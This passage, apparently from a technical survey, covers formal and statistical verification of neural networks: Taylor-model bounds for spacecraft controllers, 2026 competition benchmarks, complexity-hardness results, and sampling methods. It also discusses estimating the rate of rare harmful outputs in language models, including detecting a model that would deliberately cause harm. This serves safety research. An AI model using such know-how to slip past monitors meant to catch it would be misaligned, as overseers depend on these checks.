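has exactly the same first four coefficients. At x = 1 its polynomial of order 4 is wrong by 5, which is 500,000 times the predicted error.

Evans and Armellin argue that the extrapolated value is an upper bound because each Sᵢ is an upper bound on the terms of its order. The computed Sᵢ do bound the terms of their own orders, but they don't limit the terms of the order the program did not compute. Evans and Armellin also cite Taylor's theorem for the exponential decay of the coefficients. The terms of a convergent series do decay eventually, but the decay may not have settled into its final pattern by order 4.

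The allowance also covers only order 5, while the true remainder includes every order above 4. If each order's total is a tenth of the one before, the full remainder is about 11% larger than the order-5 term, but if the ratio is nine tenths, it is ten times as large. The error bound doesn't include the numerical integrator's error either.

The paper's figure of 92.2%, the share of the initial region that passes, depends on an extrapolation that it does not prove correct. The estimate may still be good in practice, since a well-trained controller is unlikely to produce a function as badly behaved as the example. A proof would need a bound on the fifth derivatives of the whole flight map over each piece, or a Taylor model that carries a proved error interval through the integration. Sine units don't prevent such a proof, because no derivative of sin z exceeds 1 in absolute value. The hard part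 is keeping the interval small through five layers at every integration step of a flight that lasts more than three hours.

The second case is a transfer from Earth to Mars that takes about 1,114 days, with a network of seven inputs and five hidden layers of 64 units. The event is arrival at Mars's sphere of influence, 577,000 kilometres from the planet, where the claim limits the spacecraft's speed relative to Mars. The researchers set the limit 10% above 296.25 metres per second, the highest speed among 10,000 sampled optimal trajectories. The region split into 478 pieces. In certain directions, even the smallest deviation from the planned start put the spacecraft in a piece that failed, and Evans and Armellin conclude that one could call the controller inadequate. An estimated remainder is more useful for such a finding than for a certificate of safety, because engineers can confirm a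 suspected failure by simulating a trajectory from the failed piece.

### Proving a band around a linear model

LinearizeNN, a benchmark in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, turns the missing step into a task for verification programs. Someone has already approximated a controller by a set of linear models, each for its own part of the input space. The program has to prove that the network's output Y stays within a stated band around the local model:

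Ax + b + U_low ≤ Y ≤ Ax + b + U_high for every x in that part.

If the proof succeeds, the linear model and the band form a Taylor model of order 1. A many-step analysis can then replace the network with the linear model and treat the band as a bounded disturbance.

The controller keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway using camera images. An image has far too many pixels for this kind of analysis, so the benchmark feeds the controller from a second network, a generator that produces each image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. The generator and controller together form one network with four inputs and about 203,000 parameters.

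The band relates the network's outputs to its inputs, which version 1.0 of the competition's specification language could not express. The benchmark's designers therefore added a connection that copies the inputs to the output end of the network, and a final layer that computes the linear expression. The benchmark contains 60 claims about ten such networks. Its time budget of 15 hours, an average of 15 minutes per claim, was the largest in the competition. Twelve of the thirteen competing programs entered the benchmark. One of them, SobolBox, reports a claim as proved when its search of sampled inputs finds no violation. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound", so they would not justify using the band in a later proof.

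Even a sound proof about the combined network covers only the images that the generator can make from four numbers, and these are a small fraction of all possible images. A real camera might record rain, a fresh tyre mark or another aircraft, which the generator may be unable to produce. To extend the claim to the real aircraft, someone would also have to show that every image the camera can record is close to a generated one, and bound how much the controller's output can change between the two.

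### Linearising the plant

The differential equation can be as hard to analyse as the network. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, reverse the usual roles: the equation f is the complicated function, and a small ReLU network N is the surrogate. If they can prove that f and N differ by at most ε in every output throughout a region, then every motion of the original system that stays in the region is also a motion of

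dx/dt = N(x) + d, with each component of d at most ε in size.

A safety proof for this system, with every possible disturbance d, therefore holds for the original.

The proof divides the region into boxes. On each box, it replaces f with its first-order Taylor expansion around the centre and bounds the remainder with an interval computed from the second derivatives. Comparing N with f then reduces to comparing N with a linear function, which the neural network verifier Marabou 2.0 can do.

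For f(x) = sin x and ε = 0.1, the linear expansion around 0 is x. On the box from −0.5 to 0.5, its error is at most ½ × 0.48 × 0.5² = 0.06, so it is enough to prove that N stays within 0.04 of the line. On the box from −1 to 1, the error bound is 0.42, which exceeds ε, so the program splits the box without checking the network. It also splits the box when Marabou returns an input that violates the linear comparison but satisfies the original claim when f itself is evaluated. If the input violates the original claim too, the program reports it as a counterexample.

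Mathiesen and colleagues check each output separately and split boxes mainly along the variables that make that output curved. Where an output of f is linear, the expansion is exact and a single box can be enough. They took 95 seconds to certify a three-layer network with 64 units per layer for a spacecraft model with seven state variables. An earlier method, which works on the nonlinear equation directly, had not finished after an hour.

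Trajectories can drift far apart even when ε is small, because the disturbance acts continuously. If the dynamics have Lipschitz constant L, the gap between a trajectory of f and one of N from the same start can reach ε(e^(LT) − 1)/L after time T, which is about 20 for ε = 0.1, L = 2 and T = 3. The gap stays much smaller in systems that pull trajectories together, but the reachability analysis has to show this.

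One of their experiments avoids the accumulation by certifying a network that predicts the next 50 states in a single evaluation. The network's mean squared error on held-out data was 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.04, below the tolerance of 0.1. The program certified 99.03% of the input region in under three minutes and found 29 counterexamples in the rest, which the low average error had not revealed. Since the program reports which boxes it certified, an engineer could restrict the surrogate to those.

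In the largest experiment, f was a ReLU network with 4.2 million parameters that had learned the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three state variables. The surrogate was a network with 67,000 parameters. Taylor's theorem doesn't apply to a ReLU network, so the researchers used CROWN's linear bounds instead of the Taylor expansion. Proving a tolerance of 0.6 took 89 hours and about 3.5 million boxes.

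## How the number of inputs limits what can be proved

The systems in the previous section had at most 17 state variables. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. More inputs increase the error of a Taylor expansion and make it much harder to reduce that error by splitting the region.

### Corners far from the centre

Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that a claim lets each value change by up to 1/255, one step on the usual scale. The input region is then a box with a half-width of about 0.0039. At a corner of the box every input has moved at once, so the distance from the centre to a corner is

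R = √n / 255,

where n is the number of inputs. This is 0.0088 for 5 inputs and 0.217 for 3,072.

For a box, Entesari and Fazlyab's remainders are at most ½MR² for the first-order bound and ⅙TR³ for the second-order bound. The table uses M = 20 and T = 60 from the earlier worked example.

| Inputs | Distance to a corner | First-order error bound | Second-order error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0088 | 0.00077 | 0.0000067 |
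| 3,072 | 0.217 | 0.47 | 0.10 |

If the constants are equal, the quadratic remainder is 614 times as large for the image network as for the five-input network, and the cubic remainder is about 15,000 times as large. We would have to make the box 25 times narrower in every direction to reduce the quadratic remainder to its five-input value.

The second-order bound also contains a curvature term. For this box, the term is ½λ⁺R², where λ⁺ is the largest upward curvature at the centre, so it grows by the same factor of 614. The term is exact only if the network bends most strongly towards a corner of the box, so part of the increase may be slack in the bound.

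Real networks have different constants, and training can offset the effect of dimension. Singla and Feizi's curvature penalty lowered the bound on M for a four-layer digit classifier by a factor of more than 30,000, far more than 614.

The √n also matters when comparing published results. The robustness proofs of Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab cover changes of length up to 36/255. The largest box that fits inside this ball allows changes of only 0.65/255 in each of the 3,072 values, so the proofs don't cover a claim that allows changes of a full step, 1/255, in every value.

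### Splitting on inputs or on units

Branch and bound can shrink the remainder by cutting the box into smaller ones. With n inputs, halving every side produces 2ⁿ boxes, which is 32 for 5 inputs and about 10^925 for 3,072.

Even a sensible program that cuts one side at a time produces too many boxes when there are many inputs. Halving one of n equal sides lowers R² by a fraction of 0.75/n, which is 15% for 5 inputs and 0.024% for 3,072. To halve the quadratic remainder everywhere, the program has to halve at least two thirds of the sides. That means halving four sides for 5 inputs, which gives 16 boxes, and 2,048 sides for 3,072 inputs, which gives about 10^616 boxes. Fewer boxes are needed if M is much smaller in the smaller boxes, or if the output depends mainly on a few inputs and the program can find them.

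The number of inputs also explains why programs for large ReLU networks split on units instead of inputs. If a first-layer unit gives every input the same weight, halving one side of the input box narrows the range of the unit's pre-activation by 10% with 5 inputs but by only 0.016% with 3,072, so in the larger case the unit will probably stay undecided. Splitting on the unit itself fixes it as active or inactive in each case, so with k undecided units the search ends after at most 2ᵏ cases, however many inputs there are.

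That limit can still be enormous. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 units, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 10^90. But when a network has few inputs, most combinations of on and off units cannot occur. A single layer of N units divides the space of n inputs into at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

linear regions, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. For 300 units and 5 inputs this is about 2 × 10^10. With 300 inputs or more, all 2³⁰⁰ combinations are possible. Adding inputs can therefore enlarge the search even when the program never cuts the input box.

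According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 verification competition, splits on inputs for small networks and on ReLU units for larger ones. The winner, α,β-CROWN, can split on either. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an addition to α,β-CROWN that discards settled parts of a subproblem under both kinds of split. On stability claims about controllers, the addition reduced both the size of the problem and the running time by more than half.

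### Counting coefficients

A polynomial of degree d in n variables has C(n + d, d) coefficients.

| Degree | 5 inputs | 3,072 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3,073 |
| 2 | 21 | 4,723,201 |
| 4 | 126 | about 3.7 trillion |

Storing the largest of these polynomials at eight bytes per coefficient would take about 30 terabytes. Programs such as POLAR keep a polynomial for every unit in a layer. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables and polynomials of order 4, each unit needs 1,820 coefficients, which is manageable.

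Even a quadratic approximation can be larger than the network itself. One small vision transformer in the 2026 competition has 3,072 inputs and about 76,000 parameters, so a full quadratic model of one of its outputs would have more than 60 coefficients for every network parameter. A linear relaxation needs only two functions with 3,073 coefficients each, which helps explain why the leading programs for image classifiers use linear bounds.

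The number of coefficients also determines how many sample points a stable fit requires, as Bian and Xie (2026) point out in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*. To determine a general quadratic in 3,072 variables from output values alone, we would need at least 4.7 million evaluations of the network, and they would describe only one small region. Some optimisation programs fit a quadratic to fewer points by adding a rule for choosing among the many quadratics that match them. The result then depends on that rule as well as on the network.

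Estimating the Hessian's largest eigenvalue without writing out the matrix saves memory, but it leaves the distance to the corners unchanged.

### What verifiers solved in 2026

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on nine of the benchmarks in the competition report, for comparison with these computational requirements. "Open" means that the program returned no correct answer within the time limit.

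| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| LinearizeNN | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
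| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN proved or disproved nearly every claim about networks with two to five inputs, including networks with more than 60 million parameters. But it left 77 of 200 claims undecided for vision transformers that are almost a thousand times smaller. In those 200 claims, every input value can change by up to 1/255, as in the calculation above.

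The 18 tests of VGGNet16, the largest network and the one with the most inputs, range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. If only one pixel may change, the input region has at most three dimensions, whatever the size of the image. The number of inputs that a claim allows to vary is therefore a better guide to its difficulty than the network's total, by which VGGNet16 looks like an exception. Ladner and colleagues do not state how much the pixel values may change, so the proofs that cover all the inputs may apply only to very narrow ranges of values.

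The width of the box, meaning how far each input can vary, also matters. MetaRoom, a benchmark for recognising objects indoors, uses images with 5,376 input values, yet α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 claims. The images vary only as much as they would if the camera moved by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre.

The comparison between benchmarks is rough for other reasons. The vision transformer benchmark excludes claims that a CROWN-like method could easily prove and claims that an attack refuted. Transformers also multiply internal values together, which loosens linear bounds. A small network with few inputs can still be difficult. In a benchmark on the stability of a controller with six inputs and 275 parameters, two programs settled all 80 claims and the others proved none.

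Parameter count can also matter when the number of inputs stays the same. Konstantin Kaulen's benchmark uses image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value, 6.6% of the attempts timed out on one network and 14.3% on a wider version of it. For changes of up to 8/255, about 1.3% timed out on both the narrower and the wider version.

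Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts timed out without settling the claim. Together, those attempts used almost 35 days of computing. The competition used 60 of the claims, deliberately including many slow ones, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that Kaulen also entered, shows how much splitting contributes. It searches for violations and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It proved none of the claims about CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 for CIFAR-100 and 139 for TinyImageNet. Some of that difference may come from the extra inequalities α,β-CROWN adds to its relaxation, but splitting on units is clearly practical for some networks with thousands of inputs.

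A program called ACT reported proofs of all 200 vision transformer claims, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, but this score needs particular caution. The benchmark's designers had removed the claims that attacks could refute, so a faulty program that always answered "proved" would get the same score. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may fail to expose such faults, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

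Over the whole regular track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 claims, or 94%, with one wrong answer. The 94% partly reflects which claims the designers chose. For instance, the vision transformers have only two or three layers because larger ones would be too hard to verify.

### Why some cases must be hard

Better software will settle more of these claims, but complexity theory suggests that no program can be fast on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network violates a claim is NP-complete. NP is a class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. Here a solution is an input that violates the claim, which we can check by running the network. An algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for everything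 in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

The proof turns a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three variables or their negations, and the question is whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "a or b or not c", one ReLU unit is enough:

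y = 1 − max(0, c − a − b).

This equals 0 when a and b are false and c is true, and 1 otherwise. The network adds these values over all clauses. If the sum equals the number of clauses, the input satisfies the formula.

The network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, and the construction has to exclude such values. Katz and colleagues use an expression that should be small only near 0 and 1, but it also equals 0 at x = 0.5, so it lets that value through. The repair is simple. For x between 0 and 1, the expression

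x − max(0, 2x − 1)

is zero at both ends and positive everywhere else. Requiring it to be at most zero for every input leaves only 0 and 1, and the conclusion stands.

Edoardo Manino built a benchmark of this kind for the competition, with 100 random formulas of 2 to 100 variables each. Four programs solved all of them. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns how the worst-case time grows as formulas get larger.

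*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that the hard cases of verification remain even when modest noise is added to these carefully chosen weights, which may seem unlike those of a trained network. In Hanin and Rolnick's specially built network, by contrast, modest noise removed most of the linear regions.

Bounding the Lipschitz constant is also hard. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. A safety proof needs only an upper bound, but Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed that any fast approximation must sometimes be wrong by a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network.

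*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a stronger result for networks with two hidden layers. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the Lipschitz constant within any factor. Suppose a network f outputs 0 at the origin, and its output passes through one more ReLU unit. If f is never positive, the new output is always 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise the constant is positive. An approximation within any factor must distinguish zero from a positive number, so it would determine whether f is ever positive, which is NP-hard to decide.

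These theorems do not rule out methods that work well on typical networks. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, estimate Lipschitz constants by semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices. They report tighter estimates on larger networks than earlier tools gave, when the size of a change to the inputs is measured by the largest change in any single input.

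For a fixed number n of inputs and one hidden layer of N units, a program can list all the linear regions in time that grows roughly as a power of N, but the exponent increases with n. *Parameterized Hardness* proves that computing the Lipschitz constant is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, so even a cleverer method probably can't keep n out of the exponent. If an algorithm could compute the constant in time equal to some function of n multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size, a similar algorithm, with k in place of n, could find k mutually connected points in a graph. Researchers generally believe that no such algorithm exists for the graph problem.

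### What changed in October 2026

All these hardness results depend on unproved assumptions, and two of the common ones were settled in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the worst-case time for 3-SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(δn) for some positive constant δ, where n is the number of variables. An OpenAI system refuted it, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. OpenAI also produced a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Scott Aaronson (October 2026) discusses in *The Mathocalypse*. Whether P equals NP is still open.

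| Result for ReLU networks | Assumption behind it | Status after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No fast exact verification | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| No fast exact Lipschitz constant | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| No fast approximation of the Lipschitz constant | Originally the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but P ≠ NP is enough | Stands |
| No Lipschitz algorithm that keeps the number of inputs out of the exponent | W[1]-hard problems have no such algorithm | Stands, with less support for the assumption |
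| No Lipschitz algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of inputs | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Loses its support |

Jordan and Dimakis state the theorem in the third row under the refuted hypothesis, but their argument works with P ≠ NP instead. They start from the problem of finding the largest set of points in a graph with no two joined by an edge, and approximating the size of that set to the same accuracy is NP-hard. *Parameterized Hardness* cites their theorem as an NP-hardness result.

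The proof of W[1]-hardness in the fourth row uses no unproved assumption, but its practical meaning depends on the assumption that W[1]-hard problems have no algorithm of the kind described. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a main reason to believe this. Its refutation removes that reason but doesn't provide such an algorithm. The result in the last row relied on the hypothesis, so it is now an open question.

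The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations, which often come from semidefinite programs, is NP-hard. Any limit on Lipschitz estimation that researchers had proved under the conjecture now requires only P ≠ NP. None of the results in the table relied on the conjecture.

A 3-SAT algorithm that refuted the hypothesis wouldn't by itself make verifiers faster. For example, an algorithm that takes 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would refute it but still need about 10^30 steps for 1,000 variables. Using a 3-SAT algorithm on a network would also require writing all of the network's arithmetic as true-or-false operations on individual bits. The formula would have far more variables than the network has units, so solving it could easily take longer than trying all 2ᵏ combinations of states for the k undecided units.

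## Estimating the error from samples

When a verification program times out or returns a vacuous bound, an engineer can still run the network on random inputs from the region and fit a surrogate to the outputs. The engineer can then use the errors on those samples to bound how often the surrogate is badly wrong, which gives a probabilistic guarantee.

### Fitting a linear surrogate

Li and colleagues built DeepPAC to do this for image classifiers. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", an older term for guarantees of this kind. The safety claim is that no wrong label's score overtakes the correct label's score inside a box around an image. DeepPAC checks it in three steps:

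1. Draw K inputs uniformly at random from the box and run the network on each one.
2. For each wrong label i, let Δᵢ(x) be its score minus the correct label's score. Fit a linear function gᵢ to each Δᵢ so that the largest error over all samples and labels, λ, is as small as possible.
3. Find the highest value of each gᵢ on the box. The network passes if gᵢ + λ stays below zero for every wrong label.

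The second step is a linear program, which minimises λ subject to

−λ ≤ gᵢ(x) − Δᵢ(x) ≤ λ for every sample x and every wrong label i.

An ordinary least-squares fit would minimise the average squared error instead and could leave a larger worst error. The third step needs no search, because the signs of a linear function's slopes determine the corner of the box where it is highest.

Since λ is only the worst error on the samples, other inputs may have larger ones. The scenario theorem, which comes from control engineering, limits their share. With confidence of at least 1 − η, the error exceeds λ on at most a share ε of the box, provided that K is at least (2/ε)(ln(1/η) + d), where d is the number of unknowns in the linear program. With n inputs and q labels, each of the q − 1 linear functions has n + 1 coefficients, and λ is one more unknown. The condition becomes

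K ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/η) + (n + 1)(q − 1) + 1).

The number of unknowns matters because a flexible fit can match the network at the samples without matching it elsewhere. For example, a linear function of 784 variables can usually fit 785 samples exactly, which would give λ = 0 but no information about the error on other inputs.

Li and colleagues work through a network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two labels. For ε = 1% and a confidence of 99.9%, the formula gives 200 × (6.91 + 4), or 2,182 samples. The fit is

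g(x) = −22.41 + 2.80x₁ − 9.10x₂, with λ = 9.82.

The highest value of g is −10.51, at the corner (1, −1). Adding λ gives −0.69, so the network passes. We can conclude with 99.9% confidence that it gives the correct label on at least 99% of the square.

The table applies the formula to larger inputs, with the same ε and confidence.

| Task | Inputs | Labels | Unknowns | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
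| Worked example | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2,182 |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 10 | 7,066 | 1.4 million |
| Small colour photographs | 3,072 | 10 | 27,658 | 5.5 million |
| Large colour photographs | 150,528 | 1,000 | 150 million | 30 billion |

The linear program becomes too large even sooner, because every sample adds two constraints for each wrong label. For handwritten digits, it ran out of memory at 10 gigabytes even with ε set to 40%, which would give a very weak guarantee.

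### Fixing the surrogate first

DeepPAC avoids most of this sampling by separating the fit from the guarantee. It fits the labels one at a time, fixes the resulting functions, and then draws fresh samples to measure λ. Since λ is the only unknown, the theorem requires 200 × (6.91 + 1), or 1,582 fresh samples, for any number of inputs. A poor fit makes λ larger, which may make the network fail the test, but it doesn't invalidate the guarantee. Reusing the earlier samples could invalidate it, because the surrogate was fitted to them.

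Two further shortcuts reduce the computation needed for the fit. DeepPAC can make a rough fit, then refine only the few dozen largest coefficients with new samples, leaving the rest unchanged. For large photographs, it first gives all the pixels in a 7 × 7 block the same coefficient within each colour channel, then repeatedly splits the quarter of the blocks that matter most.

Li and colleagues tested DeepPAC on 12 networks that classify handwritten digits. For each image, they looked for the largest pixel change at which the network still passed DeepPAC's check. They compared this radius with the radius within which ERAN, a verification program, could prove the label constant, and with the radius at which PGD, an attack that follows gradients, found a misclassified image. DeepPAC's radius mostly fell between the two. PROVERO, an earlier statistical program, usually gave a radius above 100/255,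 where PGD had already found failures.

Both statistical programs used ε = 1% and a confidence of 99.9%. PROVERO tests only whether at most 1% of random images in the box change label. DeepPAC also requires its surrogate to pass at the corners of the box, which random images almost never approach. For a linear function of 784 inputs with slopes of equal size, the rise from the centre of the box to the highest corner is √(3 × 784) ≈ 48 times the standard deviation of the function's values at random points.

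This makes DeepPAC's test stricter, but it still guarantees only that the network's label is correct on at least 99% of the box, which is no stronger than PROVERO's guarantee. Assuming that the network stays close to the surrogate in the corners of the box is extrapolation. The comparison with PGD suggests that it often does, but doesn't prove it for any particular image.

For large photographs, DeepPAC used 121,600 samples per image and took less than half an hour. The claim covered changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value. Among 50 images from ten classes, 30 passed on one network and 29 on another. Among 50 images from all 1,000 classes, only 10 and 6 passed. For the 1,000-class images, DeepPAC fitted a single linear function to the difference between the scores of the correct label and the highest-scoring incorrect label. This difference is harder to approximate because the highest-scoring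 incorrect label can change within the box.

A failed test can also lead to a counterexample, which refutes a robustness claim without any appeal to probability. Li and colleagues tried DeepPAC on a commercial image-recognition service whose weights they could not see. The surrogate's highest value was above zero, so they submitted the image at the corner where it occurred. The service ranked "sky" above "dandelion", its top label for the original photograph.

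### Calibrating the error by conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is another way to measure the error of a fixed surrogate. It sorts the errors on m fresh samples and uses one of the largest as an upper limit. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) use the second largest of 8,000 errors and conclude with 99.7% confidence that the error is within this limit on at least 99.9% of inputs.

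The confidence follows from a short calculation. Consider the 0.1% of inputs with the largest errors. We would expect 8 of the 8,000 samples to be among them. The limit is too low only if at most one sample is, which has a probability of

0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰ + 8000 × 0.001 × 0.999⁷⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.003.

This calculation doesn't use the number of inputs, outputs or parameters, but the method still needs a surrogate whose outputs we can bound over the whole region.

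Hashemi and colleagues study segmentation networks, which assign a label such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. An earlier version of their method trained a small ReLU network as the surrogate and computed its reachable set with a verification program. That program ran out of time or memory when many pixels could change, and the small network could approximate the segmentation network poorly.

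The new surrogate avoids both problems by including the original network. The researchers run the network on 4,000 random inputs and form the convex hull of the outputs, which is the set of all their weighted averages. For any later input, the surrogate runs the network and replaces the network's output with the nearest point in the hull. The distance between the two is the surrogate's error. The researchers use conformal prediction with 8,000 more samples to estimate a bound on this distance. Widening the hull by that bound gives a set that contains the network's output on at least 99.9% of inputs, with 99.7% confidence.

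In practice, the method compresses the outputs before forming the hull and counts the compression error as part of the surrogate's error. A pixel's label is settled if that label's lowest possible score in the widened set exceeds the highest possible score of every other label.

The largest images tested with this surrogate were street scenes of 720 by 960 pixels, labeled by a network with 12.5 million parameters. The analysis took an average of 18 minutes per experiment. The guarantee covers all 691,200 pixels at once. Separate pixel guarantees that each allowed a 0.1% chance of error would be useless, because the chances could add up to far more than 100%.

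This surrogate only turns sampled outputs into a set with a stated coverage. It is no simpler than the network and explains nothing about it.

### Failures that random samples miss

Suppose an engineer runs a network on 300,000 random inputs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300,000. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/300,000, so the engineer can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100,000. At that rate, a system that handles a million inputs a day could fail about ten times a day.

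The statement also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the samples. Suppose the region is a 100-dimensional ball centred on the original input, and all the failures lie within half the radius of the centre. That inner ball holds 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. At a billion uniform samples per second, it would take about 40 trillion years on average for one to land there. An adversary could get there at once by changing the original input by less than half the radius.

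The engineer could choose each sample's distance from the centre uniformly, so that half of the samples fall in the inner ball. But the guarantee would then apply to a different distribution, and the samples could still easily miss failures confined to a narrow range of directions. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) uses robust conformal inference, a variant for when the inputs in use are distributed differently from the samples.

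### Estimating a failure rate without finding a failure

Another approach is to model how the values inside a network vary and calculate the failure rate from that model. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a 2024 proposal from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, gives an example. If a failure requires 20 internal features to be active together, and each is active on 1% of inputs, then treating them as independent gives a failure rate of 10⁻⁴⁰. We can measure how often each feature is active by sampling, even though no practical sample is likely to include the failure.

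The basic method goes through the network layer by layer:

1. Describe the inputs by a Gaussian distribution, which has a mean for each input and a covariance for each pair.
2. Calculate the means and covariances of the next layer's activations.
3. Replace their true distribution with the Gaussian that has the same means and covariances.
4. Repeat until the last layer, where a detector flags harmful outputs, and read off the probability of a flag.

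Suppose the detector flags an output when a value exceeds 0, and the calculation gives this value a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 1. A Gaussian variable is more than six standard deviations above its mean with probability about 10⁻⁹, so that is the estimated failure rate.

But the Gaussian replacement in the third step has no proven error bound. If the value jumps to 1 on one input in a million, its mean rises by only 0.000007 and its standard deviation by about 0.00002. The estimated failure rate hardly changes, although the true rate is a thousand times higher.

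The Alignment Research Center also describes two deeper flaws. First, the method doesn't keep track of how the network computed each value. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x), and the next layer computes h(x) again and checks whether the two results agree. They always agree, but a method that treats them as independent coin flips gives a 50% probability of agreement.

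The second flaw concerns combinations of activations that no input can produce. If the model allows them, a network that checks its own activations for consistency can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong. If the model excludes them, it can assign a nonzero probability to a failure only if some input causes that failure, and finding out whether such an input exists may be computationally infeasible.

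Accurate estimation is NP-hard in general, so the Alignment Research Center aims for estimates that are good enough to reveal when a model would deliberately cause harm. As of 2024, its methods had not outperformed importance sampling, which searches for failures.

### Tests on small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared the two approaches on language models with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a model picks a particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output when the input tokens are drawn at random. The true probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion runs per model and input distribution, lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, but each method could use only about 65,000 runs.

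Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the target token more likely, then weights each input to correct for the change. An input that is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the original counts for a thousandth as much. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find input tokens that raise the target's score. One version of their method chose each input token independently, and the other accounted for how tokens act together.

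Their main alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), takes each sample's activation vector just before the output, splits it into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

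The table shows the average loss over eight input distributions, where lower is better. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to an estimate about four times too low or eleven times too high.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fitted to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
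| Importance sampling, interacting tokens | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did better on all three models. Giving QLD more samples helped only up to a point, which suggests that its independence assumption was limiting it. But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the target. Wu and Hilton give the example of SHA-256, a cryptographic function with 256 output bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, yet treating the outputs as random gives a sensible estimate of that output's probability.

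These losses also make the methods look better than they are. Many estimates were exactly zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Those probabilities would be unknown in a real safety assessment.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero, so it needs no such adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and QLD tended to overestimate. They added a method that fits a distribution to the activations, keeps the sampled activations closest to producing the target, generates variations of them, and repeats. If a tenth of the activations are kept in each of nine rounds, the estimate is 10⁻⁹.

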